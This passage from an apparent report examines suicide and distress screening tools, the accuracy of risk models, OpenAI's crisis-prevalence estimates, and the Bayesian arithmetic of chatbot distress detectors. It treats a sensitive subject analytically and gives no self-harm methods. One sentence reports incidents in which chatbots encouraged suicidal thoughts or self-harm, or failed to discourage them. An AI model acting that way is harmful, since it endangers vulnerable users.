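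The PHQ-9's error rates explain most of the gap. If 12.1% of a group are depressed and 85% of them score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, true positives make up 10.3% of the group. Of the 87.9% who are not depressed, 15% also score 10 or more, so false positives make up another 13.2% of the group. The total is 23.5%, close to what Levis and colleagues observed. The false positives arise partly because the questionnaire leaves out things an interviewer checks, such as whether the symptoms impair the person's life and whether a physical illness could be causing them.

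The overcount was worst where depression was rare. In the 17 studies where interviewers diagnosed fewer than 10% of participants with depression, the questionnaire's figure was on average 3.8 times as high as the interview's. In the 11 studies where they diagnosed at least 20%, it was on average 1.3 times as high.

Raising the cut-off does not solve the problem. Levis and colleagues found that a cut-off of 14 gave nearly the right prevalence on average, but more than half of the estimates from individual studies were at least a quarter too high or too low. In a new study, the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere from 14 percentage points below the true figure to 15 above it. Levis and colleagues compare estimating prevalence this way to reporting every positive mammogram as a case of breast cancer. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it reported the share of users its detector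 flags as the share in crisis.

The K6, a six-question scale of general distress, shows that a test can be good at estimating how many people have a condition but bad at identifying who has it. Ronald Kessler and colleagues designed it for large health surveys. Respondents rate how often in the past 30 days they felt nervous, hopeless, restless, worthless, or so depressed that nothing could cheer them up, and how often they felt that everything was an effort. Each answer scores 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, and the usual cut-off for serious mental illness is 13. A longer version, the K10, has ten questions.

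In *Screening for Serious Mental Illness in the General Population* (2003), Kessler and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 36% and a specificity of 96% for the K6 at that cut-off. If 60 people in 1,000 have a serious mental illness, the K6 would correctly identify 22 of them, miss 38, and wrongly flag 38 others. A survey would still report the correct total of 60 cases, because the number of people missed equals the number wrongly flagged. But a clinic that used the same cut-off to decide whom to help would miss most of the people with a serious mental illness.

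Neither the K6 nor the K10 asks about suicide, so a high score is a sign of distress and not of danger.

### Asking about suicide directly

Only the last question on the PHQ-9, item 9, is about suicidal thoughts, and the total score may not show how a person answered it. A person can score 24, well into the severe range, without reporting any such thoughts, while someone who has them nearly every day can score only 3. Clinicians therefore also check item 9 on its own, and any answer other than "not at all" counts as a positive screen.

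Item 9 of the PHQ-9 combines passive suicidal ideation ("thoughts that you would be better off dead") with thoughts of self-harm, so a single tick cannot show which the person meant. A widow who sees no point in living without her husband, a teenager who hurts himself to relieve tension but has no wish to die, and a man who is planning his suicide could all give the same answer.

Chung, Hanley and colleagues (2023), in *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item with the Columbia Suicide Severity*, compared item 9, the PHQ-9's suicide item, with the Columbia scale in 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders. Item 9 was positive for 846 patients and the Columbia scale for 312. About 233 patients were positive on both, so nearly three in four positives on item 9 were false alarms by the Columbia scale's standard. Item 9 also missed about 79 of the 312 patients who were positive on the Columbia scale.

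Item 9 can miss many more people in general hospitals. In *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk*, 116 of 727 adult medical inpatients screened positive on suicide-specific tools. Of those 116, 73 had not reported thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9, and 36 had screened negative for depression on the whole PHQ-9.

Some of these apparent misses may come from the period each tool covers. Item 9 asks about the past two weeks, while other tools also ask about suicide attempts at any time in the past. *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth With Type 1*, a study of young people with diabetes, compared item 9 with one of these tools, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ). Among patients with type 1 diabetes, item 9 caught 60% of those whom the ASQ flagged. When the researchers left out the ASQ's question about past attempts, the figure rose to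 92%. The numbers were small, but most of the apparent misses seem to have been young people with an earlier attempt and no recent thoughts of suicide.

The US National Institute of Mental Health developed the ASQ for use in medical settings. Patients answer four yes-or-no questions about whether they have wished to be dead in the past few weeks, have felt in that time that they would be better off dead, have thought about killing themselves in the past week, and have ever tried to. A single yes is a positive screen and leads to a fifth question, about whether the patient is having thoughts of suicide right now. A yes to that makes the screen "acute".

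The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) covers what the person is thinking of doing in more detail. In its short version, the screener, the interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead or not wake up in the past month, and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves in that time. The interviewer asks the next three questions only if the second answer is yes: whether the person has thought about how, whether they have had some intention of acting, and whether they have worked out a plan they intend to carry out. The interviewer finally asks everyone whether they have ever done, started or prepared to do anything to end their life, and if so, whether that was in the past three months.

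The Columbia scale's guidelines treat a wish to be dead, or thoughts of suicide without a method, as low risk. Thinking about a method is moderate risk, and intent, a plan or suicidal behaviour is high risk. Clinics differ on which answers count as a positive screen, so two hospitals using the scale may flag different patients. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* notes that most studies count any recent ideation as positive, but one excludes passive ideation. It also calls the evidence on the scale's accuracy mixed.

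Researchers have measured these tools against very different standards:

| Tool | People screened | Standard of truth | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Item 9 | 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders | Columbia scale | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Item 9 | 151 patients with multiple sclerosis | Diagnostic interview | 62.5% | 95% |
| ASQ | Young emergency patients | Longer questionnaire on suicidal thoughts | 96.9% | 87.6% |
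| ASQ | Adult medical and surgical patients | Longer questionnaire on suicidal thoughts | 100% | 89% |
| ASQ in Urdu | 300 hospital patients | Clinician's assessment | 94.2% | 73.9% |
| Columbia screener, thoughts about how or worse | 18,684 psychiatric emergency patients | Suicide within one week | 56.5% | 75.6% |

The ASQ's figures for young people and adults, which *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* reports, are the best in the table, but they come from the easiest comparison, between two forms filled in a few minutes apart. Patients will probably admit to suicidal thoughts on both forms or hide them on both. In *Urdu-Language Translation and Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Tool*, clinicians assessed the patients in person. The ASQ still flagged 65 of the 69 people they judged to be at risk, but it also flagged 60 others. The multiple sclerosis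 figures, from the review by Patrick and Connick, are the least certain, because the percentages imply that only eight of the 151 patients had suicidal thoughts.

The Columbia screener's figures look worse than the others' because researchers compared its results with deaths over the following week, whereas they compared the others' results only with another measure of what patients were thinking at the time.

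### Following one screen with another

Asking everyone a short question produces many false alarms, and fully evaluating everyone takes too much time, so health services use the short question to decide who gets a longer assessment. The US Veterans Health Administration did this on the largest scale. *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening and Prevalence of Positive Screening Results* (Bahraini, Brenner and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme's first year. Staff asked item 9, gave the Columbia screener to anyone who screened positive, and referred those who screened positive again to a clinician for a full evaluation.

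In outpatient clinics, staff asked about 4.1 million veterans item 9, and 142,632 of them, or 3.5%, screened positive. About 97,000 of these veterans had a Columbia screener on record, and 17,000 of them, or 0.4% of everyone asked item 9, screened positive again. Nearly a third of those positive on item 9 had no Columbia screener on record. The screener was new that year, and for the first months staff could choose another assessment instead. Among the 8,715 patients with a recorded full evaluation, clinicians judged 737 to be at high risk of suicide in the coming minutes to days and about half to be at low risk.

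A positive answer to item 9 was more often followed by signs of high risk in emergency departments and urgent care centres than in outpatient clinics. The share of patients who were positive on item 9 was almost the same, at 3.6% in emergency and urgent care, so that item alone would not have shown the difference. But 58% of those patients were then positive on the Columbia screener, compared with 12% in outpatient clinics, and skipped screeners explain only a small part of the gap. Clinicians judged the immediate risk to be high in 34% of emergency evaluations and 8.5% of outpatient ones.

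People who answer "not at all" to item 9 never reach the second screen, so that screen can remove false alarms but cannot catch people the first one missed. In the clinics that Chung and colleagues studied, starting with item 9 would have missed about a quarter of the patients whom the Columbia scale flags. The veterans' system stopped using item 9 as its first screen in November 2020. According to *VA's implementation of universal screening and evaluation for the suicide risk identification programme*, it now starts with the Columbia screener and requires that every patient be screened with it at least once a year.

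Smaller projects also screen in stages. Lipinska, Boland and colleagues tested a sleep app with survivors of sexual assault in South Africa (*Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia*, 2026). They followed any positive answer on item 9 with the Columbia questions, because they did not consider item 9 an adequate measure of current suicidal thinking. They assessed 59 people for suicide risk and referred 8 to a specialist.

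### Present thoughts and future acts

A patient's answers can show fairly well whether they are having suicidal thoughts now, but they are a much weaker guide to whether the patient will later attempt suicide. The Columbia screener's result in the table comes from *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022), which followed every patient at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department over 20 months. With thoughts about how to attempt suicide as the cut-off, the screener flagged 56.5% of those who died by suicide within a week and 41.4% of those who did within a year.

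Of the 3,776 patients who scored at or above that cut-off, 7 died by suicide within a week and 37 within a year. The other 99% had also told a nurse that they were thinking about how to end their lives and needed help whatever happened next, so their positive screens were not necessarily wrong. Doctors admitted about half of the 3,776 to hospital straight away. If treatment saved some of them, each success appears in the statistics as a false alarm. About a fifth of all patients lacked a complete screen, so the estimates also depend partly on how Bjureberg and colleagues filled in the missing answers.

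Full evaluations have the same weakness. Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, examined 269,374 evaluations of 153,736 veterans, 385 of whom died by suicide within a year. For 133 of the 385, a clinician had judged both the immediate and the longer-term risk to be low. Suicide within 30 days was about three times as common after a "high" rating of immediate risk as after a "low" one, but "low" ratings were so much more common that they preceded half of those deaths. Only about one "high" rating in 800 was followed by a suicide within 30 days.

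Saulnier and colleagues also looked at signs that clinicians find reassuring, such as hope for the future and social support. After accounting for patients' other characteristics, they found that none of these signs was associated with a lower risk of suicide. A detector should therefore not readily lower its score when a user mentions a supportive sister or a holiday next month.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* that these algorithms are no better than older risk scales and not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They reviewed 53 studies, covering 35 million records, of algorithms that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records and insurance data. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the algorithms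 labelled more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. Of the people they labelled high risk for suicide, about 6% died that way.

Study design accounts for some of the more impressive results in this field. Many researchers start with people known to have harmed themselves and then choose a comparison group, often of similar size. Spittal and colleagues found a sensitivity of 82% for self-harm in studies of this type, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups. They judged only 3 of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

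One objection to Spittal and colleagues' conclusion is that the low sensitivity comes partly from the cut-off. Where a study gave several cut-offs, they used the one that flags the top 5% of patients. In one large study, that 5% included 48% of the people who died by suicide over the next 90 days, nearly ten times what a random 5% would be expected to include. They also cite a simulation in which follow-up calls were cost-effective even if the algorithm found only 17% of future cases, provided its specificity was 95%. They reply that more than half of the people who die are still outside the flagged group and may miss help that would have worked for them. That reply is stronger when a low score means less care than when everyone gets the usual care and the flag only adds a phone call.

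A second review from 2025 is more encouraging. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues examined 167 models and identified five that predicted well in external validation, which means testing a model on people whose data weren't used to build it. Two of the five, OxMIS and the Simon model, were also adequately calibrated. But only 14 of the 167 models had any external validation, and 27 of the 29 validation studies were at high risk of bias.

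The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Seyedsalehi and colleagues mainly report how well models rank people by risk and whether the predicted probabilities are right. Spittal and colleagues accept that the ranking is often good, but they ask what happens when a hospital sets a cutoff and treats everyone below it as safe. A model can correctly estimate a patient's risk of suicide over the next year at 2%. A clinician could use that estimate in a conversation about care, but could not tell from it whether this patient is one of the two in a hundred who will die by suicide.

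### What guidelines advise

British guidelines reject using risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets care. After self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends that a mental health professional give the patient a psychosocial assessment to understand why they harmed themselves, find out what they need and see that they are offered it. Spittal and colleagues support this approach and add that several treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and safety planning, reduce repeated self-harm without any need to sort patients by risk first.

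American bodies give more mixed advice. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adults for depression, though its Canadian and British counterparts do not. The Task Force does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care, because it considers the evidence insufficient to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. It had earlier warned that many people who die by suicide were not in mental health care but had seen another kind of doctor in the preceding months. Some of them might have disclosed suicidal thoughts if asked.

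Clinicians can ask patients whether they are suicidal without trying to predict which of them will die. NICE objects to using a score to decide who gets care, and the Joint Commission wants staff to find people who are suffering now. A chatbot company can follow both by asking about suicide and offering help when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking, and by never treating a low score as proof that a user is safe.

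### From questionnaires to free text

Staged questions also suit chatbots well. A chatbot can set a low threshold for asking a gentle question, then wait for the answer before doing anything more intrusive. The Columbia screener's questions are in a sensible order to follow. If the widow writes that she wants to be with Tom again, the chatbot can ask whether she has been wishing she were dead, and her reply will be far more informative than a closer analysis of her first message. As in the clinics, though, anyone the detector misses at the start will not be asked.

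Detectors also need time windows, as questionnaires do. "I tried to kill myself when I was nineteen" is a positive answer on the ASQ, but it would not count as positive on the Columbia screener under the veterans' rules, which count suicidal behaviour only if it happened in the past three months. Neither rule is wrong, but a detector's developer has to choose one and tell the people who label the test cases. Users often leave out the date, so the detector may need a "time unknown" category, or the chatbot may have to ask when it happened.

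Third, developers have to retest a cut-off on each new group of users. Item 9 had almost the same positive rate in outpatient clinics and emergency departments, but a positive answer indicated very different levels of danger in the two settings. The PHQ-9's specificity differed by 25 points between two groups with the same disease. A cut-off that works in a therapy app may therefore fail in a homework helper, even if the detector and the wording of the message are identical.

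A questionnaire's accuracy figures do not carry over to a detector, because a questionnaire asks everyone the same thing and a detector works from whatever a person chose to write. A veteran who ticks "not at all" when asked about suicide has given an answer, though it may be false. *Utilizing digital predictive biomarkers to identify Veteran suicide risk* notes that many veterans who die by suicide had given that answer. A user who spends an hour on a spreadsheet and never mentions suicide has given no answer, but the detector will record a low score in both cases.

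Researchers who validate a questionnaire also interview people with low scores, so they can count those who hid suicidal thoughts on the form but admitted them in the interview. A distress detector's test labels usually come from people who have read only the text. If a suicidal user wrote only about a spreadsheet, they will label the text "no crisis" and count the detector's failure to flag it as correct. The detector's measured sensitivity therefore covers only people whose words gave some sign of danger.

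Questionnaires also do not reach everyone. Staff completed item 9 for 94.5% of eligible veterans in outpatient clinics, but in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, which covers American Indian patients, records showed a completed ASQ for only 62.7%. In Stockholm, patients without a complete screen were more often men and more often had psychotic or substance use disorders. A hospital can at least identify the patients it did not screen and follow up with them, whereas a chatbot company has no list of the users who did not disclose their thoughts.

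A chatbot could close part of this gap by asking its users the ASQ or Columbia questions. It would still need its own validation study, because people may answer a chatbot more or less openly than they would a nurse. If the chatbot asks only the users its detector has flagged, the study would also need to include interviews with some users the detector did not flag.

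## How rare crises are in chatbot traffic, and what that does to precision

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. It counted both the users active in a given week and the messages they sent:

| Signs that OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | – |
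| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | – | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as in unit. Users count towards the 0.15% only if they had a conversation with explicit signs of planning or intent. The 0.05% message figure also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without any plan. The widow's wish to be with Tom again could therefore count towards the message figure but should not count towards the user figure.

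OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis and warned that they could change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour changed. Because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how the company measures them can greatly affect the result.

### What the press made of the figures

Journalists turned the percentages into numbers of people and did not always keep OpenAI's definitions. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied 0.15% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people whose conversations indicate plans to harm themselves. V2 Radio, a British station, opened its report by saying that 1.2 million people a week have conversations that indicate they are planning suicide, and included OpenAI's word "potential" only in the next sentence. It also described the 0.15% as users who "send messages" with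 explicit signs, although OpenAI had counted users by their conversations. A reader could easily take 0.15% for the share of messages, but OpenAI's figure for messages is only a third as high, even though it uses a broader definition.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the number of users with signs of serious mental health emergencies at roughly three million. This number probably came from adding up the three user groups in the table, which total 0.37%, or 2.96 million of 800 million users. But OpenAI had noted that the groups overlap, so the sum counts some people more than once. It also includes people strongly attached to ChatGPT, whom OpenAI listed separately from those in an emergency.

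NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) refers to more than a million weekly users who "discuss suicide and self-harm". A student writing an essay on *Hamlet* or someone worried about a friend may discuss suicide without showing any intent, so the number of users who discuss the subject must be higher than the number OpenAI counted.

A month earlier, NPR had put the number of people expressing suicidal plans or intent at 1.35 million by applying the same 0.15% to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The rise from 1.2 million to 1.35 million therefore reflects ChatGPT's growth and is not evidence that its users had become more suicidal. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a raw count of incidents combines how often harm occurs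 per use, how much people use the system and how readily anyone reports the harm.

Researchers were still citing the 0.15% estimate in November 2026, for example in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot users with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems. By then the estimate was a year old, and the traffic it described had been changing. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). More personal use could mean a higher share of messages about suicide. But the share of requests from users aged 18 to 24, an age when suicidal thoughts are common, fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, which could lower that share. Only a new measurement could show which effect is larger.

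### Messages, conversations, users and years

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9% of messages. If every message with signs of suicidal thinking fell into that category, about one in 38 messages in it would show such signs. The others would be about break-ups, family quarrels, loneliness and the like.

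The 1.9% is only a rough guide to how much of the traffic is emotional. As Rijo explains, an LLM gives each message in OpenAI's usage data one of 23 labels. If the office worker complains about the deadline and asks for help with an email to the manager, the message will probably count as writing. The data also leave out people under 18, people who have deleted their accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their chats. Users who write about suicide may be more likely than others to opt out.

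OpenAI also sorts messages by purpose. One category is "expressing", which its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. This includes opinions about films and excludes questions about how to stop feeling miserable, so it does not measure distress either.

Comparing these rates requires care because one event produces a different rate in each unit. Suppose 100 people each send 40 messages in a week, spread over five conversations. One of them writes two messages about wanting to die, both in the same conversation.

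| Unit | Cases | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages | 2 of 4,000 | 0.05% |
| Conversations | 1 of 500 | 0.2% |
| Users active that week | 1 of 100 | 1% |

The user rate is 20 times the message rate, although both describe the same person. To convert one rate into the other, a researcher would need to know how many messages people send and how many of a suicidal user's messages mention suicide.

OpenAI's figures don't show how many messages with signs of suicidal thinking each suicidal user sends. When ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, they sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 25 per user per week. At that volume, 0.05% of messages is about 8.8 million a week, and 0.15% of users is about a million people. Dividing the messages by the people gives eight or nine each, but this isn't a reliable estimate for suicidal users because the message figure also includes vaguer signs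 from people outside the 0.15%, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those people there are.

Survey rates also usually cover a year, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week. Platformer cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, which is 84 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's rate for a whole year would still be 0.15% if the same users made up the 0.15% every week, but it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. OpenAI has not said where between 0.15% and 7.8% the actual yearly rate falls.

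Even a yearly rate from OpenAI would not be comparable with the survey's rate, because the survey asked young Americans about serious thoughts of suicide, while OpenAI counted users worldwide who typed explicit signs of planning or intent. A student may have serious thoughts of suicide, report them in a survey, and use ChatGPT only for chemistry homework. The gap between 12.6% and 0.15% therefore does not show that ChatGPT's users are unusually safe, or that OpenAI's detector misses most of the people in danger.

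For such comparisons, Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing out who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. They did this for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In one database of AI incidents they found 12 matching reports for 2025, but estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Six of the reports concerned individuals, so nearly all of the estimated cases come from reports about large groups of users. The 12 and the 110,025 can't be compared directly, because the first counts news reports and the second counts conversations.

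### Working out precision with Bayes' rule

Prevalence matters to a detector's developer because it largely determines how many flags are right. Real crises that the detector flags make up a share of all cases equal to sensitivity times prevalence. False alarms make up a share equal to the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, times the share of cases that are not crises. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

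precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is known. Take an invented detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, which is higher than any of the suicide questionnaires achieved. In a million cases it would produce these results:

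| Prevalence | Real crises | Crises flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |

The first row is a test set with as many crises as non-crises, the second uses a prevalence close to what researchers found in a mental-health app, and the last two use OpenAI's estimates for users and messages. The detector is equally good in every row. It raises about 10,000 false alarms in each of the last three rows, because nearly all the cases are ordinary, but the number of real crises falls from 10,000 to 500 across those rows.

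OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, noting that even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if a disease affects one person in 10,000. At that prevalence, the hypothetical detector would raise about 105 false alarms for every real case it found.

A detector with a precision of 4.5% can still be useful. One in 22 flagged messages is a real case, compared with one in 2,000 messages overall. That may justify a gentle question from the chatbot, but it would be a poor reason to alert a relative. People also could not read all the flags. With 2.5 billion messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 25 million false alarms daily. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of reviewers who already cannot keep up.

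Developers also have to measure specificity in the same unit as prevalence. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, with each mistake independent of the others. An ordinary user who sends 25 messages a week then has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, fewer than one flagged user in 100 would be a real case, even if the detector caught every real case. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same users, which would reduce the 22%, but developers still can't use specificity measured on messages to calculate precision for users.

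Clustering causes a different problem for people who are merely sad. Most traffic consists of messages like requests for pancake recipes, which almost any detector can leave unflagged. Messages about relationships and personal reflection make up only 1.9% of traffic. If all the false alarms fell on those messages, a detector with 99% specificity across all traffic would wrongly flag more than half of the ordinary messages in that category. A company that wants to know how its detector treats the widow has to measure specificity on messages from people like her.

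### Why a good test result does not carry over

Researchers can rarely observe a sharp drop in precision in real data because they seldom know which flags are wrong. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) studied a case in finance where they could check. Their detector used sudden price moves to identify when official US economic announcements occurred, and they compared its detections with the official release dates to see which were real.

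On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, when every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detections was false. On the first Fridays of each month, when 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false. On a range of business days when only about 10% of candidates were real, 82% of detections were false. Averaging the precision from the first two settings would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third, but its actual precision was 18.3%.

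Bayes' rule predicted a precision of 17.7% for the third setting. Huang and colleagues based each prediction on the sensitivity they had measured in that setting, which was 90% on Federal Reserve dates and about two-thirds in the other two. Prevalence explains most of the collapse in precision, but developers should not assume that a detector's sensitivity will stay the same on new traffic. The PHQ-9's specificity also varied between groups of patients.

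A test in which real cases are common is also a poor guide to the false-alarm rate. Suppose a second detector has the same sensitivity as the invented one but a specificity of only 90%. In a balanced test, the first detector has a precision of 99% and the second 90%, so a buyer might reasonably choose the second if it were cheaper. At a prevalence of 0.05%, their precision drops to 4.5% and 0.5%, and the second detector raises ten times as many false alarms for each crisis it finds.

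### How selective a flag would have to be

The likelihood ratio shows how far a detector is from a given precision. It is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which for the invented detector is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the odds before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the odds that a message is a real case are 1 to 1,999. A flag raises them to 95 to 1,999, which is the 4.5% precision in the table.

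For half of the flags to be right, the odds after a flag must be even, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1,999. At 95% sensitivity, the false-alarm rate could then be at most 0.0475%, or about one false alarm per 2,100 ordinary messages, compared with one per 100 for the invented detector.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this calculation to the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent offence before trial. If 3% of defendants are arrested for one, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right. Published evidence suggests that current tools have likelihood ratios of 2 to 6. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help, because the same people remain above the threshold.

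Crisis detectors should be able to do much better than the court tools, because a suicidal user may state an intention outright, while a court tool has to predict a future act from records such as past arrests. A ratio in the thousands is conceivable for explicit statements, but much harder to imagine for the message about the neighbour and the dog, which many people could write for innocent reasons.

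A second check can raise precision. If a second detector with the same error rates reads only the flagged messages, 4.5% of the messages it reads are real crises, compared with 0.05% of all messages. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, 82% of the messages that both flag are real crises, and those messages include 90% of all crises. But two language models trained on similar text will probably misclassify many of the same messages, so the real gain would be smaller. Asking the user directly is a better second check because the answer adds new information.

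### Prevalence estimates from imperfect detectors

All these calculations assume the prevalence is known, but OpenAI's estimates also depend on detection. If the company simply counted flagged users, its figure could be as far off as the PHQ-9's figure for depression.

The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The apparent rate, meaning the share of cases that the detector flags, consists of real cases it found and false alarms:

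apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. These error rates are illustrative, because OpenAI gave none with its estimates and did not say whether it had corrected for errors. The true rate would then be 0.0005 divided by 0.899, or about 0.06%. Of every million users, the detector would flag 1,500, including about 1,000 false alarms. Among 800 million weekly users, the true number would be about 450,000 people instead of 1.2 million.

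The answer depends heavily on tiny changes in specificity. With the same apparent rate of 0.15% and the same sensitivity of 90%, the true rate could be any of these:

| Specificity | True rate |
|---:|---:|
| 99.85% | 0% |
| 99.90% | 0.06% |
| 99.95% | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 0.16% |
| 100% | 0.17% |

In the first row, false alarms alone account for every flag. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean that at least one input was wrong. The apparent rate can also be too low. If the detector almost never raised a false alarm but missed half of the real cases, with a specificity of 99.99% and a sensitivity of 50%, the true rate would be 0.28%, nearly twice the apparent rate.

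Measuring specificity this finely takes a lot of labelling. Suppose clinicians check 10,000 ordinary users and find that the detector wrongly flagged 10 of them, a specificity of 99.9%. Because of sampling error, the long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.11%. Clinicians could estimate false alarms more precisely by checking a sample of flagged users, but they would still have to check a huge number of unflagged users to count the misses.

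Newer methods use the detector's full range of scores instead of a yes-or-no flag. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2026) describes one that uses labelled cases to measure how often positive and negative cases receive each range of scores. It then finds the mix of the two that best explains the scores in a new, unlabelled set, and gives a range of plausible prevalences instead of a single number. In the paper's experiments, these ranges were narrower than those of existing methods when the classifier was good and there were plenty of labelled cases.

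Tests of the method used simulated data, virus sequences and product reviews, among other things, mostly in samples of 250 or 1,000 items. Samples of that size would usually contain no cases of a condition with a prevalence of 0.05%, so the method's performance on events as rare as suicidal messages is unknown. The method also assumes that real cases in the new data have the same spread of scores as the labelled ones. If a chatbot company labels mostly explicit statements of intent but its users tend to hint, the users' messages will score lower than the labelled examples, and the company will underestimate how many people are in danger.

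## How detectors read distress in text, and where they go wrong

Whether a detector recognises a hint depends on how it turns words into a score. The simplest detectors look for alarming words, and the most complex have several language models vote on a message.

### From word lists to language models

A keyword detector compares each message with a list of words and phrases and flags any match. It runs quickly and takes little compute, and a reviewer can see which word triggered a flag. But a match doesn't show whom the word refers to or whether the writer means it. For *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) collected 8,346 posts from the social network Bluesky by searching for words linked to suicide, hopelessness and being a burden. An LLM classified 26% of the posts as expressing the writer's own suicidal thoughts. Correcting for the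 errors that human annotators found in a sample raises the estimate to about a third. The other posts included news, jokes, fiction and posts about other people.

A longer list of terms is of limited help. Wang and colleagues had an LLM propose terms from Chinese group chats and two psychology experts check them. The resulting list has 3,508 entries, including 1,366 indirect ones such as abbreviations and euphemisms. The researchers searched only groups devoted to suicide, yet 35% of the chat segments they found contained no risk.

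A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Developers often start with BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels on thousands of posts. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new post shows distress. Because it uses the surrounding words, it can learn that "killing me" is weak evidence of distress when it appears near "deadline".

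A classifier trained on an LLM's labels also learns any mistakes in them. Chhetri and colleagues had the same LLM label another 9,988 posts for signs of mental distress more broadly, and trained small classifiers on the results. The best classifier reproduced the LLM's labels with an F1 of 0.905 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). But two people checked 250 of the LLM's labels and found that only 42 of its 152 flags concerned the writer's own distress, so nearly three in four were wrong. Measured against their judgement, the LLM's F1 was 0.431. Neither annotator had clinical training, but many of the LLM's errors were obvious, such as flagging awareness campaigns and supportive messages to other people.

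Other classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a simple classifier can learn which numbers tend to belong to worrying messages. It may flag "I hope I don't wake up tomorrow" even if its training examples expressed the wish in other words. But it may also flag "My brother hopes he won't wake up tomorrow", which is about someone else but probably has similar numbers. A second check by an LLM, like the one in Ash, can remove such mistakes. Stamatis and colleagues add that Ash's developers trained its embedding classifier on real users' messages rather than invented ones.

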